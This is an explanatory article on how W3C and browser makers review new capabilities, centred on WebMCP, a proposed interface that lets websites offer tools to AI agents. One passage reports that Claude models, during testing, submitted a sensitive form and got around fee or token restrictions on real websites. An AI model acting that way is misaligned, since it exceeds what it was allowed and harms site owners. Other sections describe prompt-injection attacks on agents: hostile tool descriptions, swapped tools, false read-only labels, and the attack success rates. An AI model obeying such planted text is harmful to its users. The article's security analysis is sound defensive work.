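# How web standards bodies should gate agent-facing capabilities before they ship

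## Who decides what a browser lets a website do?

A web browser fetches pages from websites and runs the code in them. Because that code comes from strangers, the browser limits what it can do. A page can draw text and play sounds, but it cannot read a phone's sensors or the files on a disk unless the browser offers a way to. Each thing a browser lets a website do is a *capability*. For more than a decade, browser makers and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes many of the web's standards, have argued about which capabilities websites should have. Much of the argument is about *gates*, the checks a capability must pass before it reaches ordinary users.

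Some of the newest browser capabilities are meant for *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks on websites for a user. Philippe Le Hegaret, who heads technical strategy at the W3C, cites a count by the network company Cloudflare in which daily requests from agents grew by more than 1,700% in the year to September 2026, though he warns in *W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era* (2026) that such figures cover only one company's traffic. Agents mostly use a site by reading the page's structure and taking screenshots. WebMCP, a proposed browser interface that Google and Microsoft wrote, would instead let the site offer them *tools*, which are named actions with descriptions and typed inputs that an agent can call. In the demonstration on Google Chrome Labs' *WebMCP* page, a tool called "bookSlot" takes a date, time, name and email address and reserves a consultation. WebMCP is an *agent-facing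 capability*, meaning one whose purpose is to let agents read or operate a website.

### Engines

A browser's engine turns a site's code into a working page. The three most important engines are Blink, WebKit and Gecko. Blink is part of Chromium, the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome and Microsoft builds Edge. Apple's Safari uses WebKit, and Mozilla's Firefox uses Gecko. Many other browsers are also built on Chromium, so a change to Blink can reach people who have never installed Chrome. The choice is narrower on phones. According to *Mobile Browsers and Cloud Gaming* (2025), the outcome of an inquiry by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, mobile browsers are the main gateway to the web on phones, and several of the markets for them work badly. The inquiry examined Apple's requirement that all browsers on iPhones use WebKit, including those made by other companies.

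Formally, each browser engine's makers decide only for their own engine. In practice, a capability in one engine can force the makers of others to adopt it. For example, the "-webkit-" prefix marked certain styling properties as specific to one family of browsers, but so many developers of mobile sites used them that their pages looked wrong or failed elsewhere. The notes on Mozilla's *CSS vendor-prefix compatibility* (2012) page describe the result as a "Prisoner's Dilemma". The other engines' makers would all be better off if none of them copied the properties, but any who held out alone would leave their users with broken pages. According to the same notes, copying a prefixed property has the drawback of coming close to legitimising it.

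Mozilla gave in and followed Edge and Opera in supporting the `-webkit-` prefix, as SitePoint's *It's Time to Rethink Vendor Prefixes in CSS* recounts. The WHATWG, a standards group that the browser vendors steer, standardized the practice only after browsers had adopted it. Its *Compatibility* standard collects features that browsers need for what it calls "the de facto web".

Undoing a release is hard for the same reason. Google's developers will remove a feature only if a very small proportion of users depend on it and better alternatives exist, according to *What are Blink Intents?*, Chrome for Developers' guide to how Blink changes. AppCache, an early way of making sites work offline, was eventually removed after its use on production sites showed that it was badly designed. Sites had to cope with the flawed design until then, which is the practical argument for gating features before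 release.

### The W3C and its documents

The W3C is a membership organisation open to companies, universities, public bodies and others. Each Member names one representative to the Advisory Committee, which reviews plans for new groups and proposed standards. The paid staff, known as the Team, run the process. Community Groups and Working Groups do most of the technical writing. Anyone can join a Community Group, and its participants can start drafting without the Members' approval. A Working Group needs a charter stating what it may work on, which the Members review before work begins. Only a Working Group can move a document along the standards track.

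The documents look alike to outsiders and differ a great deal in weight. W3C sorts the main ones like this in its guide to document types:

| Document | Review behind it | Endorsed by the W3C? | Advice to software makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Group report | No formal review | No | May implement, at their own risk |
| Working Draft | No formal review; the Working Group agrees to publish it but need not agree on all its content | No | May implement, at their own risk; feedback welcome |
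| Candidate Recommendation Snapshot | Public review, and formal review by other W3C groups | No | May implement; feedback welcome |
| Recommendation | Formal review by Members, software developers and W3C groups | Yes | Should implement |

Only a Recommendation is a finished standard, and the W3C forbids citing the other three as W3C standards. At the later stages, Working Group members also commit to license their patents royalty-free to anyone who implements the text, which no vendor can arrange alone. For a Community Group draft, the commitments cover only what the participants contributed.

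On 18 August 2025, the W3C shortened the track by one stage, moving the Advisory Committee's review to the Candidate Recommendation and removing the separate stage after it (W3C (2025)). The same revision added an early round of comment on charters. François Daoust of the W3C staff told Members that this was meant to avoid "bad surprises", meaning comments that arrive after everyone else has agreed (Daoust (2025), in *Process 2025*). If someone registers such a comment as a *formal objection*, the W3C must resolve it before the decision stands. The Team must refuse to advance a document while a formal objection is open, under W3C's *Organize a Technical Report Transition (2025 Process)*.

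The Technical Architecture Group (TAG) looks after the design of the web as a whole and reviews proposals for their effect on everything else that browsers do. The Advisory Committee elects eight TAG members, and the Team appoints three more, whose appointments must be ratified by the TAG and the W3C's Advisory Board. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, has a seat for life. Not every election is contested. There were only four nominees for the four seats that opened on 1 February 2026, so W3C declared all of them elected.

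TAG members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their employers. The W3C also bars its Team from appointing anyone whose employer already has a person on the group, and it reported that this rule disqualified several candidates for the 2026 term. Browser vendors' staff can still serve. W3C's *Web Platform Design Principles* (2026), the TAG's main body of guidance, has two editors, one from Mozilla and one from Google. The Google editor, Jeffrey Yasskin, is also one of the TAG's three chairs.

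### Publishing a standard and shipping code

W3C approval and browser adoption are separate decisions made by different people, though news reports often treat them as the same event. The W3C controls what it publishes as a Recommendation, but it doesn't control what any browser contains, and it calls its standards voluntary in its statement of purpose. Google decides what goes into Chrome, and Apple decides what goes into Safari.

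A feature can become a web standard without shipping in every major browser, or ship without becoming a standard. The W3C made MathML, a language for displaying mathematics on web pages, a Recommendation in 1998, but Chrome has supported it continuously only since 2023. In September 2026, WebMCP was a draft Community Group report and not on the standards track, yet sites could already use it with real visitors in Chrome and in the browser built into ChatGPT, as Nabors (2026) pointed out in *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents*.

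Browser vendors publish *standards positions*, their views on other people's proposals, but these views can differ from what the vendors build. The WebKit project cautions that its positions do not reflect what WebKit has implemented, and that it may have to build something it dislikes. Mozilla was in that situation with the -webkit- properties.

### From explainer to default

Suppose some engineers at Google want to let websites read a phone's air-pressure sensor. A hiking site could then show altitude. Pressure also changes from one storey of a building to the next, so the readings might help a site work out which floor someone lives on. This hypothetical capability would go through Chrome's usual process.

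The engineers first write an explainer, a document that describes the need and proposes an interface, and publish it on the code-sharing site GitHub. Anyone can comment. Someone would probably raise the worry about floors at this stage, but the engineers don't have to act on it.

Next they might bring the draft to a Community Group, where the weight of an objection depends on the group's rules. An earlier draft of the charter for the Web Machine Learning Community Group, which now hosts WebMCP, gives participants seven days to object to a decision made at a meeting, with clear technical reasons. If the group stays divided, it picks an option with substantial support and encourages the dissenters to develop a rival version, which the draft charter describes as preferable to blocking progress. An objector in a group with such rules can therefore slow or split the work but cannot end it.

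To start on the code, the engineers post a notice, called an *Intent*, on a public mailing list, saying that they mean to prototype, test or ship something. The prototype sits behind a flag, a setting that is off until a user turns it on. Few people are exposed at this stage, so it is a sensible time to ask outsiders for their views. The engineers can answer the W3C's questionnaire on security and privacy, request a TAG review, and ask Apple and Mozilla for standards positions. WebKit's contributors choose between "support", "neutral" and "oppose", after giving others in the project at least seven days to disagree. "Oppose" means that they consider the proposal harmful in its current state. A reviewer who thought of the floors could raise the issue publicly in any of these places.

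The next step, which is optional, is an *origin trial*. A website signs up for an experimental capability and receives a token, and the browser turns the capability on for any page that carries the token, without visitors doing anything. If the hiking site joins, it can read its ordinary users' pressure sensors from that day, subject to any permission the browser asks for. Only one of Blink's API owners, a small group of experienced Chromium contributors, has to approve the trial. The trial is temporary and limited to sites that enrol, but it already exposes the public to the capability, so a gate applied only at full release comes late.

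To release the sensor fully, the engineers post an Intent to Ship, which three API owners must approve. The sensor is then on by default, perhaps for a growing share of users at first, and Google can still withdraw it if something goes wrong.

Meanwhile, the sensor may or may not be moving through the W3C. To become a standard, it needs a Working Group whose charter covers it, and W3C Members can formally object to that charter and later to the finished text. Chrome's release process, as Chrome for Developers describes it, doesn't require the sensor to wait for any of this. That is partly justified, because a Working Group has to plan how it will demonstrate adequate implementation experience before its text can become a Recommendation, and someone must write the code to get that experience. But formal objections can halt only the charter or the standard. Anyone who wants to halt the release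 has to persuade Google, or hope that other browser engines refuse to implement the sensor and that websites then lose interest.

### Whose needs come first, and what counts as dangerous

The W3C's design principles include a rule for such disputes. They put the needs of users first, then those of web page authors, browser makers and specification writers, in that order, with theoretical purity last. Applied to the sensor, the rule puts the privacy of the person in the flat ahead of the hiking site's convenience, and both ahead of Google's schedule.

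The ranking is explicitly not absolute, since browser makers have a limited number of engineers and a feature that is painful for authors will not reach users either. Brian Kardell, now a member of the TAG, considers it a principle rather than a mechanism. He gives the example of MathML, where users would benefit from good support for mathematics, but that support is complex and expensive to build and its value is harder to appreciate. The ranking also appears in a Group Note, which neither the W3C nor its Members endorse. Reviewers can therefore cite the ranking, but it gives them no power to enforce it.

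Agents raise the question of who counts as the "user." Le Hegaret says users are humans, and that browsers and agents are both software acting for them. On that reading, an agent's need for tidier, faster websites doesn't belong at the top of the ranking unless it serves the person the agent is acting for.

Past arguments over capabilities have mostly been about tracking, access to hardware and deception. An interface that listed every font on a user's machine would have helped sites recognise that machine again, so the TAG recommended a font picker that reveals only the font the user selects. W3C's *Geolocation* (2025) standard covers a capability that tells a site where the user's device is. The old JavaScript command "alert" opens a box that looks like part of the browser, which scam sites exploit; W3C judges that the command would probably not be accepted if proposed today.

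None of these dangers is enough by itself to decide whether browsers should allow a capability. Supporters of a risky capability can reply that users who cannot do a task on a web page will install an app, which is riskier, and the design principles partly accept that argument. The usual compromise is a permission prompt. But the same principles warn that people often lack the context to decide well, and that those who see frequent prompts grow tired of them and start clicking out of habit.

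Agents also bring the danger of *prompt injection*, in which an agent reads text as data but obeys it as an instruction. Le Hegaret compares it to cross-site scripting, in which an outsider gets hostile code to run inside a page that the user trusts. Browser makers have spent years building defences against hostile code, but a prompt injection attacker may need only ordinary words in a web page, a document or a tool's reply.

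## What do agent-facing capabilities do, and what can go wrong?

An agent that gets no help from a website has to work out what a page offers from the page itself. Some agents use screenshots to decide where to click. Others read the page's HTML, the code that describes its content, or the *accessibility tree*, an outline of headings, labels and buttons that browsers prepare for screen readers. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that converting a page from one of these views to another can drop or change some of the text. Two agents on the same page may therefore read different things.

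The agent rereads the page after each action. To buy a lamp, it might have to dismiss a cookie notice, open the basket, find Friday in a pop-up calendar and press a button. Each reading uses *tokens*, the small units of text by which AI companies charge for their models, and the agent can misread something at every step. WebMCP lets the shop offer the whole purchase as one action.

### A tool called placeOrder

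WebMCP has two forms. In the *imperative* form, the site writes its tools in JavaScript. Following the pattern in Chrome for Developers' *Imperative API*, a shop's page could run this:

```js
await document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: 'placeOrder',
  description: 'Buy everything in the basket with the saved card.',
  inputSchema: {
    type: 'object',
    properties: {
      deliveryDate: { type: 'string', description: 'YYYY-MM-DD' },
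      giftNote: { type: 'string' }
    },
    required: ['deliveryDate']
  },
  annotations: { consequentialHint: true },
  execute: async ({ deliveryDate, giftNote }) => {
    const order = await submitOrder(deliveryDate, giftNote);
    return `Order ${order.id} placed. Total: ${order.total}`;
  }
});
```

The agent learns what the tool is for from its name and description. The input schema, written in a standard notation called JSON Schema, lists what the agent may send, which here is a required delivery date and an optional gift note. `execute` is a callback, meaning code that runs when someone calls the tool. In this example it calls `submitOrder`, the function behind the shop's ordinary "Buy" button.

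When the page loads, this script runs and the browser adds `placeOrder` to the page's list of tools. An agent can find the tool only by visiting the page, which Chrome for Developers (2026) notes as a limitation of WebMCP. The agent may be part of the browser or an extension the user has installed. It gives its language model the tool's name, description and schema along with the user's request. If the user has said "get it here by Friday", the model calls `placeOrder` with the date 2026-12-11. The browser passes the date to the callback, and the shop's code runs in the open tab. The user is already logged in, so the order goes through on their account and card. The callback's last line then returns a short text to the model, which reports to the user or continues with the task.

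WebMCP borrows concepts from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI systems to tools on servers without involving a web page. The main difference is that WebMCP tools are inside the page.

In the *declarative* form, the site annotates an ordinary HTML form and the browser turns it into a tool:

```html
<form toolname="placeOrder"
  tooldescription="Buy everything in the basket with the saved card."
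  action="/order">
  <label for="deliveryDate">Delivery date</label>
  <input type="date" id="deliveryDate" name="deliveryDate" required>
  <label for="giftNote">Gift note</label>
  <input type="text" id="giftNote" name="giftNote">
  <button type="submit">Buy</button>
</form>
```

The browser works out the input schema from the form's fields. When an agent calls this version, the browser brings the form into view and fills it in, but the user has to click "Buy". A site can remove that step by adding the `toolautosubmit` attribute (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026, *Declarative API*).

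The imperative version has no such click built in. The shop can use a label, `consequentialHint`, to suggest that the agent or the browser ask the user first. Site code can also call `requestUserInteraction` to ask for the user's input partway through a call. In an April 2026 copy of the WebMCP draft specification, the steps for that function were only "TODO: fill this out", and the security and privacy section was empty.

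Developers strongly prefer the imperative form. *Incubation* (2026), the W3C TAG's public record of its WebMCP review, includes figures from Chrome's origin trial in August, given by Dominic Farolino of Google, one of the proposal's main contacts. Sites had registered imperative tools about 172 million times and declarative ones about 20,000 times. These figures count registrations rather than uses, and a page may register its tools every time it loads, so a few busy shopping platforms could account for much of the gap. Still, developers are choosing the form that leaves software to decide whether to ask the user.

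### Speed, cost and success rates

The most detailed evidence that WebMCP helps agents is nekuda's *WindTunnel benchmark run* (2026). It covers 49 tasks on eight websites, including an appointment book, an event-ticketing site and an invoicing system. It tested ten methods on every task, five using WebMCP and five using screenshots or page structure. Each method had three or six attempts per task, for a total of 2,352 attempts. The WebMCP agents succeeded in 97% of attempts, compared with 84% to 94% for the other methods. They were also 3 to 11 times cheaper and 3 to 4 times faster.

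nekuda has a commercial interest in this area. When Idan Levin cited the benchmark to the TAG, he disclosed that it was his company's, in a comment that argued for WebMCP. The company does publish the wording of each task, the automatic check for success and the results by method, and the breakdown by length of task is less flattering than the headline. In the table, a method "solves" a task if most of its attempts pass.

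| Type of task | Tasks | Solved with WebMCP | Solved without it | WebMCP cheaper by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question (1–2 steps) | 21 | 105 of 105 | 92 of 105 | 6.0× |
| Short action (3–5 steps) | 16 | 80 of 80 | 75 of 80 | 7.8× |
| Long action (6–10 steps) | 8 | 40 of 40 | 35 of 40 | 10.4× |
| Transaction (8–15 steps) | 4 | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 11.7× |

The savings grow with the length of the task, because an agent that reads pages has to reread them at every step, while a tool returns a short result. But WebMCP did not improve the success rate for transactions, the category that includes `placeOrder`, though four tasks are too few to prove much either way. Some of its advantage in other categories came from pages that one method could not handle. All three screenshot agents failed every time to list an appointment studio's services, while an agent reading the accessibility tree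 listed them correctly in all six attempts.

Farolino told the TAG that independent developers had found WebMCP "3-8x cheaper" and "4-5x faster" than operating the page. He linked to one report and said more were coming. These figures also come through an interested party, but an improvement is plausible because one call takes less work than ten screenshots.

Tools can also make agents slower and more expensive. *The Tool Illusion* (2026) compared three systems that give web agents tools on WebArena, a set of self-hosted test websites, and found that having tools generally raised the average token cost. The increase was largest for a system with a very large library of tools. Some tools written by language models were also of little use. A shop's own engineers should write better ones, so the result probably has little bearing on a page with five good tools, but it would matter for a site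 that registers several hundred.

A test of WebMCP by people with no commercial interest in it would be fairer. The University of Mannheim's *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* has a suitable design. It uses four simulated shops and a separate agent for each way of accessing them, and gives every agent the same searches and checkouts. However, it covers MCP, not WebMCP.

### Six things that can go wrong with one tool

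In November 2025, Victor Huang of Microsoft listed WebMCP's dangers in *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* (Huang, 2025). He starts with the information an agent may have: the user's identity in the browser, personal details, browsing history, perhaps payment information, and whatever it has picked up on other websites. Most of the hazards below come from his list, applied here to the lamp shop.

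The first risk is a hostile description. The shop writes the description of `placeOrder` that the agent reads, and it can put anything there, including instructions that have nothing to do with lamps. A language model takes in instructions and data as one sequence of text, so it may follow them.

Outputs carry the same danger, even when the shop is honest. If the shop is a marketplace and its confirmation includes a message from the lamp's seller, the seller can address the agent directly. Guidance for websites from Chrome for Developers (2026) asks developers to put an `untrustedContentHint` on tools that return text written by other people, so that the agent treats that text as untrusted. The hint helps customers' agents only if the shop is honest and remembers to add it.

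A tool can also request more information than it needs. Huang compares a dress search that takes a size and a price with one that also takes age, location and whether the user is pregnant. An agent that knows the answers may fill them all in to be helpful, giving the shop details that an anonymous visitor never chose to share. `placeOrder` could do this with one extra line in its schema for a date of birth. A person might balk at that field on a form, but the imperative version doesn't have to show one.

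A tool can also do something other than what its description says. Huang gives an innocent example, in which a tool called "finalizeCart" might either show the final basket or pay for it. If the agent guesses wrong, the user, the site and the agent's maker can each blame another. Huang writes in his slides that this is not really a security concern, but a deliberate mismatch would be. For example, `placeOrder` could start a monthly subscription instead of making a single purchase. The registration steps in the draft specification check that the tool's name is well formed and that its description isn't empty. They don't compare the description with the code, and it's hard to see how a browser could check an English description against a program.

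Even an honest shop's page can mislead an agent, because pages routinely load scripts from advertisers and other outside suppliers, and those scripts can register tools too. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when one of these scripts is hostile. Agents running on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were given four jobs, including a shop checkout. When the script replaced the real tool with a fake one, the agents called the fake and leaked data in 94% to 100% of runs on average, depending on the method, but they then finished fewer than one job in five. Misleading descriptions worked less often, in 36% to 61% of runs, but the agents still completed more than 80% of their jobs, so the user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

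Lee and colleagues also tried changing only a tool's labels. Falsely marking the hostile tool as read-only, meaning it changes nothing, raised the average success rate from zero to 87%. Newer models have since replaced all three that they tested. A hostile script on a checkout page can already do plenty of damage without WebMCP, but WebMCP also gives it a way to reach the agent, which may know things about the user that were never on the page.

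The fifth hazard is that an agent can carry data from one site to another. Browsers are designed to stop one website from reading another's data, and WebMCP keeps some of this separation. By default, other websites can't see a page's tools, and neither can frames from other sites embedded in the page. But these rules apply only to the tools, not to what the agent remembers. An agent that has just read the user's email can put a line of it into `giftNote`, either by mistake or because it followed instructions in some text it read, and the shop receives that line as part of an ordinary order.

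Finally, the agent may act without the user knowing. For example, a user might ask whether the lamp could arrive by Friday and then find that the agent has bought it. Chrome for Developers describes WebMCP tools as running visibly on the page. This is true of declarative forms, which the browser fills in on screen, but an imperative callback displays only what its developer programs it to display. Users also have no obvious way to see which tools a page offers, as the TAG has noted.

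### How often do injections work?

In indirect prompt injection, hostile text reaches an agent through content it reads rather than from its user. Nathan Parker of Chrome's security team calls this the primary new threat to all browsers with agents (Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*). Measured success rates range from zero to 95%, mostly depending on how hard the attacker tries.

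Prompt injection attempts are already common enough to collect in bulk. Chen and colleagues, from the AI company Perplexity and two American universities, examined pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. They built 32,187 test cases around injections they found on live websites. The injections succeeded on only a few percent of tasks when replayed word for word. The researchers then used an automated attacker to analyze each failure, rewrite the injection and try again. The average success rate across the agents rose to 79%, and the highest was 95%.

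Their attacker could reset the test environment after each failure and read a critique of what the agent had done, which a criminal can't do through a victim's browser. But anyone can buy access to a commercial agent and practice on it, so the higher figures are a reasonable guide to what a determined attacker might achieve, and the lower ones to what agents mostly face today.

Hand-written attacks do badly against good models. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) found that none succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 in its main browser test, excluding a faulty banking task. In another test, attacks failed against Sonnet 4.6 even when its instructions told it to follow any notices on the page. The main test had only 16 attacks per model, though, and if the true success rate were one in six, all 16 would still fail about one time in twenty. The result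 fits what Chen and colleagues saw before they let their attacker adapt.

Two other benchmarks produced intermediate results. In *ANGLER*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested eight agents on nine simulated websites and checked whether each site's records had changed, instead of trusting the agent's account. Attacks succeeded 20% of the time with an attacker that learned from its failures and 15% with one that didn't. They also reduced the agents' success rate on their proper tasks from 62% to 44%. Some of these attacks added text to the user's own request, which a web page can't do, so the averages don't describe web content alone. *INFUSE* (2026) found that injections compromised 19.6% of runs on average, and that more capable models were not reliably safer. Injections compromised 26.3% of runs with GPT-5 and 8.4% with the much smaller GPT-5-Nano.

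Filtering out hostile text before an agent reads it is hard because web pages are full of harmless instructions ("click here", "enter your postcode"). When Chen and colleagues asked general-purpose models to spot injections, the highest-scoring one, GPT-6 Astra, wrongly flagged about 14% to 15% of clean pages. At 14%, an agent that visits ten clean pages has roughly a three-in-four chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. Small detectors that the researchers trained for the job wrongly flagged only 1% to 7% of clean pages. Some models recognised an injection when asked to look for one but followed the same text during a task.

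### Whose job is it to fix this?

Agents also go wrong on ordinary websites that don't use WebMCP, even when no attacker is involved. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes what Claude models did on real websites during testing and internal work. In one category of cases, Claude submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. In another, it got around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal, but it has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

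WebMCP's supporters conclude that the fix belongs outside WebMCP. On a call with the TAG in early August, Farolino said that many of the security concerns people raise about WebMCP are really about AI agents using the web. A careless agent can already type someone's social security number into a pizza site's form. He argued that no browser interface could stop Claude from reading his email and putting personal details into the wrong website, because the mistake happens inside the agent. If reviewers attribute these problems to WebMCP and it is then abandoned, the problems will remain.

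Matthew Atkinson, a member of the TAG, found that reasonable up to a point, but objected that adding an interface for agents would make agentic AI part of the web platform. Agents can already use websites, at their own risk and their makers'. He thinks additions to the platform should improve on the status quo, and that W3C would make matters worse if it added the interface while the security and privacy issues were still open. Lola Odelola, also of the TAG, agreed and added that W3C shouldn't standardise a practice just because it is widespread in the industry.

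Supporters respond that WebMCP *is* an improvement. Sarah Drasner, who joined the call in support of the proposal, said that reviewers should compare what happens with and without WebMCP, since agents already scrape pages and encounter prompt injections. Levin argued more concretely in the TAG's thread that an agent that calls tools has less untrusted page text to process, and that a dedicated interface gives everyone one place to control and monitor what agents do.

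The point about control is valid only if someone applies the controls. When Google's engineers asked to start the origin trial, the security paragraph in Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* (2026) said that agents "should implement safeguards" against prompt injection and against passing on sensitive information without the user's consent. It didn't say who would make sure they did. Chrome for Developers (2026) tells agent makers that nobody can guarantee safety inside the model itself, and recommends protections around it. It says an agent should deal only with websites relevant to the task, assume that a tool changes something unless the tool is clearly labelled otherwise, and check with the user as needed. It adds that a second model, kept away from untrusted text, can compare each planned call with what the user asked for.

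These measures are sensible, and a browser maker can build them into its own agent, but the developer of a browser extension might not. Some of the measures also depend on labels that the site supplies, and Lee and colleagues show how much an attacker can do with a false read-only label.

The strength of each side's case depends on the hazard. Farolino is right about hostile text in a seller's message and email that ends up in a gift note, since any agent that reads pages faces these problems and refusing WebMCP would fix neither. The false read-only label and the swapped tool exist only because sites have an interface for describing actions to agents. The extra field for a date of birth falls in between, because ordinary forms can have one too, but a schema can hide it from the user. For these hazards, "solve it in the agent" means asking every agent maker to defend against something the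 platform has just introduced. Huang asked in 2025 where WebMCP's responsibilities should end and the agent's begin, and left the question open.

Running Drasner's comparison could settle part of this question. It would test the same agent, attacker and shop once with tools and once without. The existing figures can't replace that test because Lee and colleagues attacked agents through their tools, while Chen and colleagues attacked them through web pages, and the two teams used different models and attackers.

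## What does a self-review questionnaire catch?

Before outsiders review a new capability, the W3C wants the designers to look for security and privacy problems themselves by writing answers to the 22 questions in its *self-review questionnaire*. WebMCP's designers finished their answers in June 2026, so we can compare what the W3C asked with what can go wrong in the lamp shop's `placeOrder` tool.

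### Where the questions came from

In November 2014, Mike West (2014) of Google sent the TAG's mailing list the first draft of the questionnaire, written for groups that were about to publish a specification and might lack security expertise. He said the idea resembled the Chrome team's internal reviews, and he liked that it set a low bar. People at the W3C were still debating whether to make such reviews compulsory, but West thought the questions were worth publishing either way.

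West later passed the document to Yan Zhu, and Jason Novak of Apple and independent researcher Lukasz Olejnik then took over from her. The current version, W3C's *Self-Review Questionnaire* (2025), has editors from Apple, the browser company Brave and the W3C. The TAG publishes it jointly with the Privacy Working Group and the Security Interest Group, which review other groups' proposals for privacy and security.

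The editors ask to hear about anything the questions missed. Since W3C's *Self-Review Questionnaire* (2021), they have added a question about data hidden inside other data, such as the time and place stored in an uploaded photo. They have also tightened the rule on personal information. Specification authors, who in 2021 had to take steps to minimise the harm from exposing it, must now prevent that harm, or minimise it if prevention isn't possible.

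It is less clear whether proposal authors must complete the questionnaire. W3C (2019) told Working Groups that considering security and privacy was mandatory. That same month, hober (2019), replying for the TAG, told one proposal's authors that the TAG was "trying to require" the questionnaire for every review request. The current text says "please" and asks authors to work through the questions early, while the design is easy to change, and to return to them as it develops.

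A TAG review can also start without answers to the questionnaire. Marcos Cáceres (2026), a TAG member, opened the WebMCP review on 10 June and left the questionnaire box on the form unticked. Two weeks later, Farolino (2026) asked for a link to the answers and explained that the request had gone in before the proposal's authors were ready to file it.

### What authors have to answer

Most of the questions concern what a website could learn. Authors list what the feature reveals to the site the user is visiting and, separately, to *third parties*, such as advertisers whose content the page includes. They also have to list identifying details that a site can already get by other means. Each extra detail can help with *fingerprinting*, which means recognising a browser by its combination of settings and hardware.

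Authors must then consider whether the feature could work with less information. For example, a site that recommends restaurants may need only the user's city, not an exact position. W3C gives a cautionary example from one of its own security features, Content Security Policy, whose violation reports let one site work out where another had redirected a visitor. The group responsible eventually had to make the policy less precise.

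*Persistent state* is anything a site can leave on a device and find again later. People rarely delete it, so authors may need to make stored values less distinctive or change them regularly. A separate question covers whether a site could connect someone's private browsing session with their ordinary one, and whether anything stays on the device afterwards.

The questions about hardware draw on attacks researchers have already found. A precise enough gyroscope can work as a microphone, and a light sensor can help an attacker learn whether the user has visited certain links. USB and Bluetooth devices are a separate worry, because some of their makers never expected a website to send them anything.

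Authors should also write sections called "Security Considerations" and "Privacy Considerations" in the specification itself, for the people who will build the feature or use it on their sites. Pasting in the questionnaire answers is not enough. If the authors think their feature is harmless, they should say so there and be ready to justify it.

W3C's self-review questionnaire ends with ways to reduce a risk, including dropping the feature. It describes this as possibly the simplest option and recommends discussing it as an exercise, but no answer to any question requires dropping the feature.

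### The Battery Status API

The sensor question includes a warning that even short-lived data, like the battery's status, may identify a user. The warning stems from a capability that let a page read a device's charge level, whether it was charging, and the estimated time until the battery was full or empty. A site could use this to save someone's work before their laptop died. When the specification became a Candidate Recommendation in 2012, its authors judged that the information had minimal impact on privacy, so browsers could provide it without asking permission.

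Three years later Olejnik, who went on to help edit the questionnaire, and three colleagues found that the readings could track people. A script running on two sites could read the same charge level and time remaining within a short period and link both visits to one device, even if the user had cleared cookies in between. Firefox on Linux also reported the charge so precisely that a script could work out the battery's capacity, which changes slowly and can identify a device for longer.

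In 2016, Steven Englehardt and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton surveyed a million websites and found only two fingerprinting scripts that read the battery status, but these proved that the attack was in use outside research. Mozilla had already made Firefox's battery readings less precise, and in March 2017 it removed websites' access to them. WebKit's developers also removed their code, while Chromium kept the feature. W3C lists the specification as a Working Draft dated October 2024. Its editor, Anssi Kostiainen, also chairs the Community Group working on WebMCP.

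The questionnaire might not have prevented this. It would have made the authors list each value that a page could read, but they had already considered privacy and reached the wrong conclusion. They might only have repeated the mistake when reviewing their own work. The excess precision was also in one browser's code, where people answering questions about a design are unlikely to look.

The questionnaire now gives some protection against attacks like the one on the Battery Status API, because its editors have added that attack to the text. A list of old attacks is less helpful to people designing a new kind of capability.

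### Putting the questions to `placeOrder`

None of the 22 questions mentions AI agents, so WebMCP's self-review had to use questions written for other purposes. The table matches each of the tool's six hazards with the closest question and summarises the review's answer.

| What could go wrong | Closest question | WebMCP's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A description or reply contains hostile instructions | Can a site send data to the underlying platform? | Yes, as structured data that follows a declared schema |
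| The tool asks for a date of birth it doesn't need | Does the feature expose the minimum information? | Yes; the site's developer decides what a tool asks for |
| The tool starts a subscription instead of placing one order | None | None |
| An advertiser's script replaces the tool | How does the feature treat third parties? | Sites can restrict embedded frames and choose which other sites see a tool |
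| The agent copies private email into the gift note | None, except an invitation to name missing questions | The authors raise the risk themselves and assign it to agents |
| The agent buys the lamp without the user knowing | Can a site influence the browser's own interface? | Yes; a read-only label may lead an agent to skip a confirmation |

The question about the underlying platform comes close to covering prompt injection. W3C tells spec authors not to assume that the platform will handle incoming data safely, and to limit or structure what they send. WebMCP's data is structured, but this offers less protection when the recipient is a language model, which also reads the text inside the structure. For example, a seller's message telling the agent to buy a second lamp would fit the schema.

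The third-party question concerns a real weakness, but WebMCP's answer doesn't address it. W3C asks about any third party whose content the page includes, and notes elsewhere that these third parties can get their own scripts to run in the page. The controls in WebMCP's answer apply to embedded frames and to other sites. An advertiser's script that the shop loads directly into its page runs as the shop's own code, so neither control stops it from registering a tool. Lee and colleagues attacked agents this way.

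Another answer does admit the problem of excess data. It calls the problem a "novel challenge" for people who build agents, but adds that the danger is no greater than with tools outside WebMCP.

Many of the "no" answers depend on this division between WebMCP and the agent. Huang posted the draft answers for comment in *Add security and privacy questionnaire*. In the draft, the answer to whether WebMCP reveals information about the user's device was "No." A commenter replied that a site could offer a tool with fields for the operating system and processor model, and that an agent on the user's computer could easily fill them in. Another commenter responded that the agent would be the one revealing the information, as it might in any web form.

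The same disagreement came up over sensors. One side argued that if a site from before AI had asked visitors to type in a reading from a Bluetooth device, nobody would say the site had access to the device. The other side replied that an agent might hand over the reading without the person explicitly choosing to share it.

The reply is the stronger argument, because someone who types a reading into a form has at least had a chance to think about it, and the agent may take that chance away. WebMCP can therefore make the reading much easier for a site to get without giving the site any new access to the device. The question about persistent state has a similar gap. WebMCP's tools disappear with the page, so "no" could be a truthful answer even if the agent remembers everything it read there.

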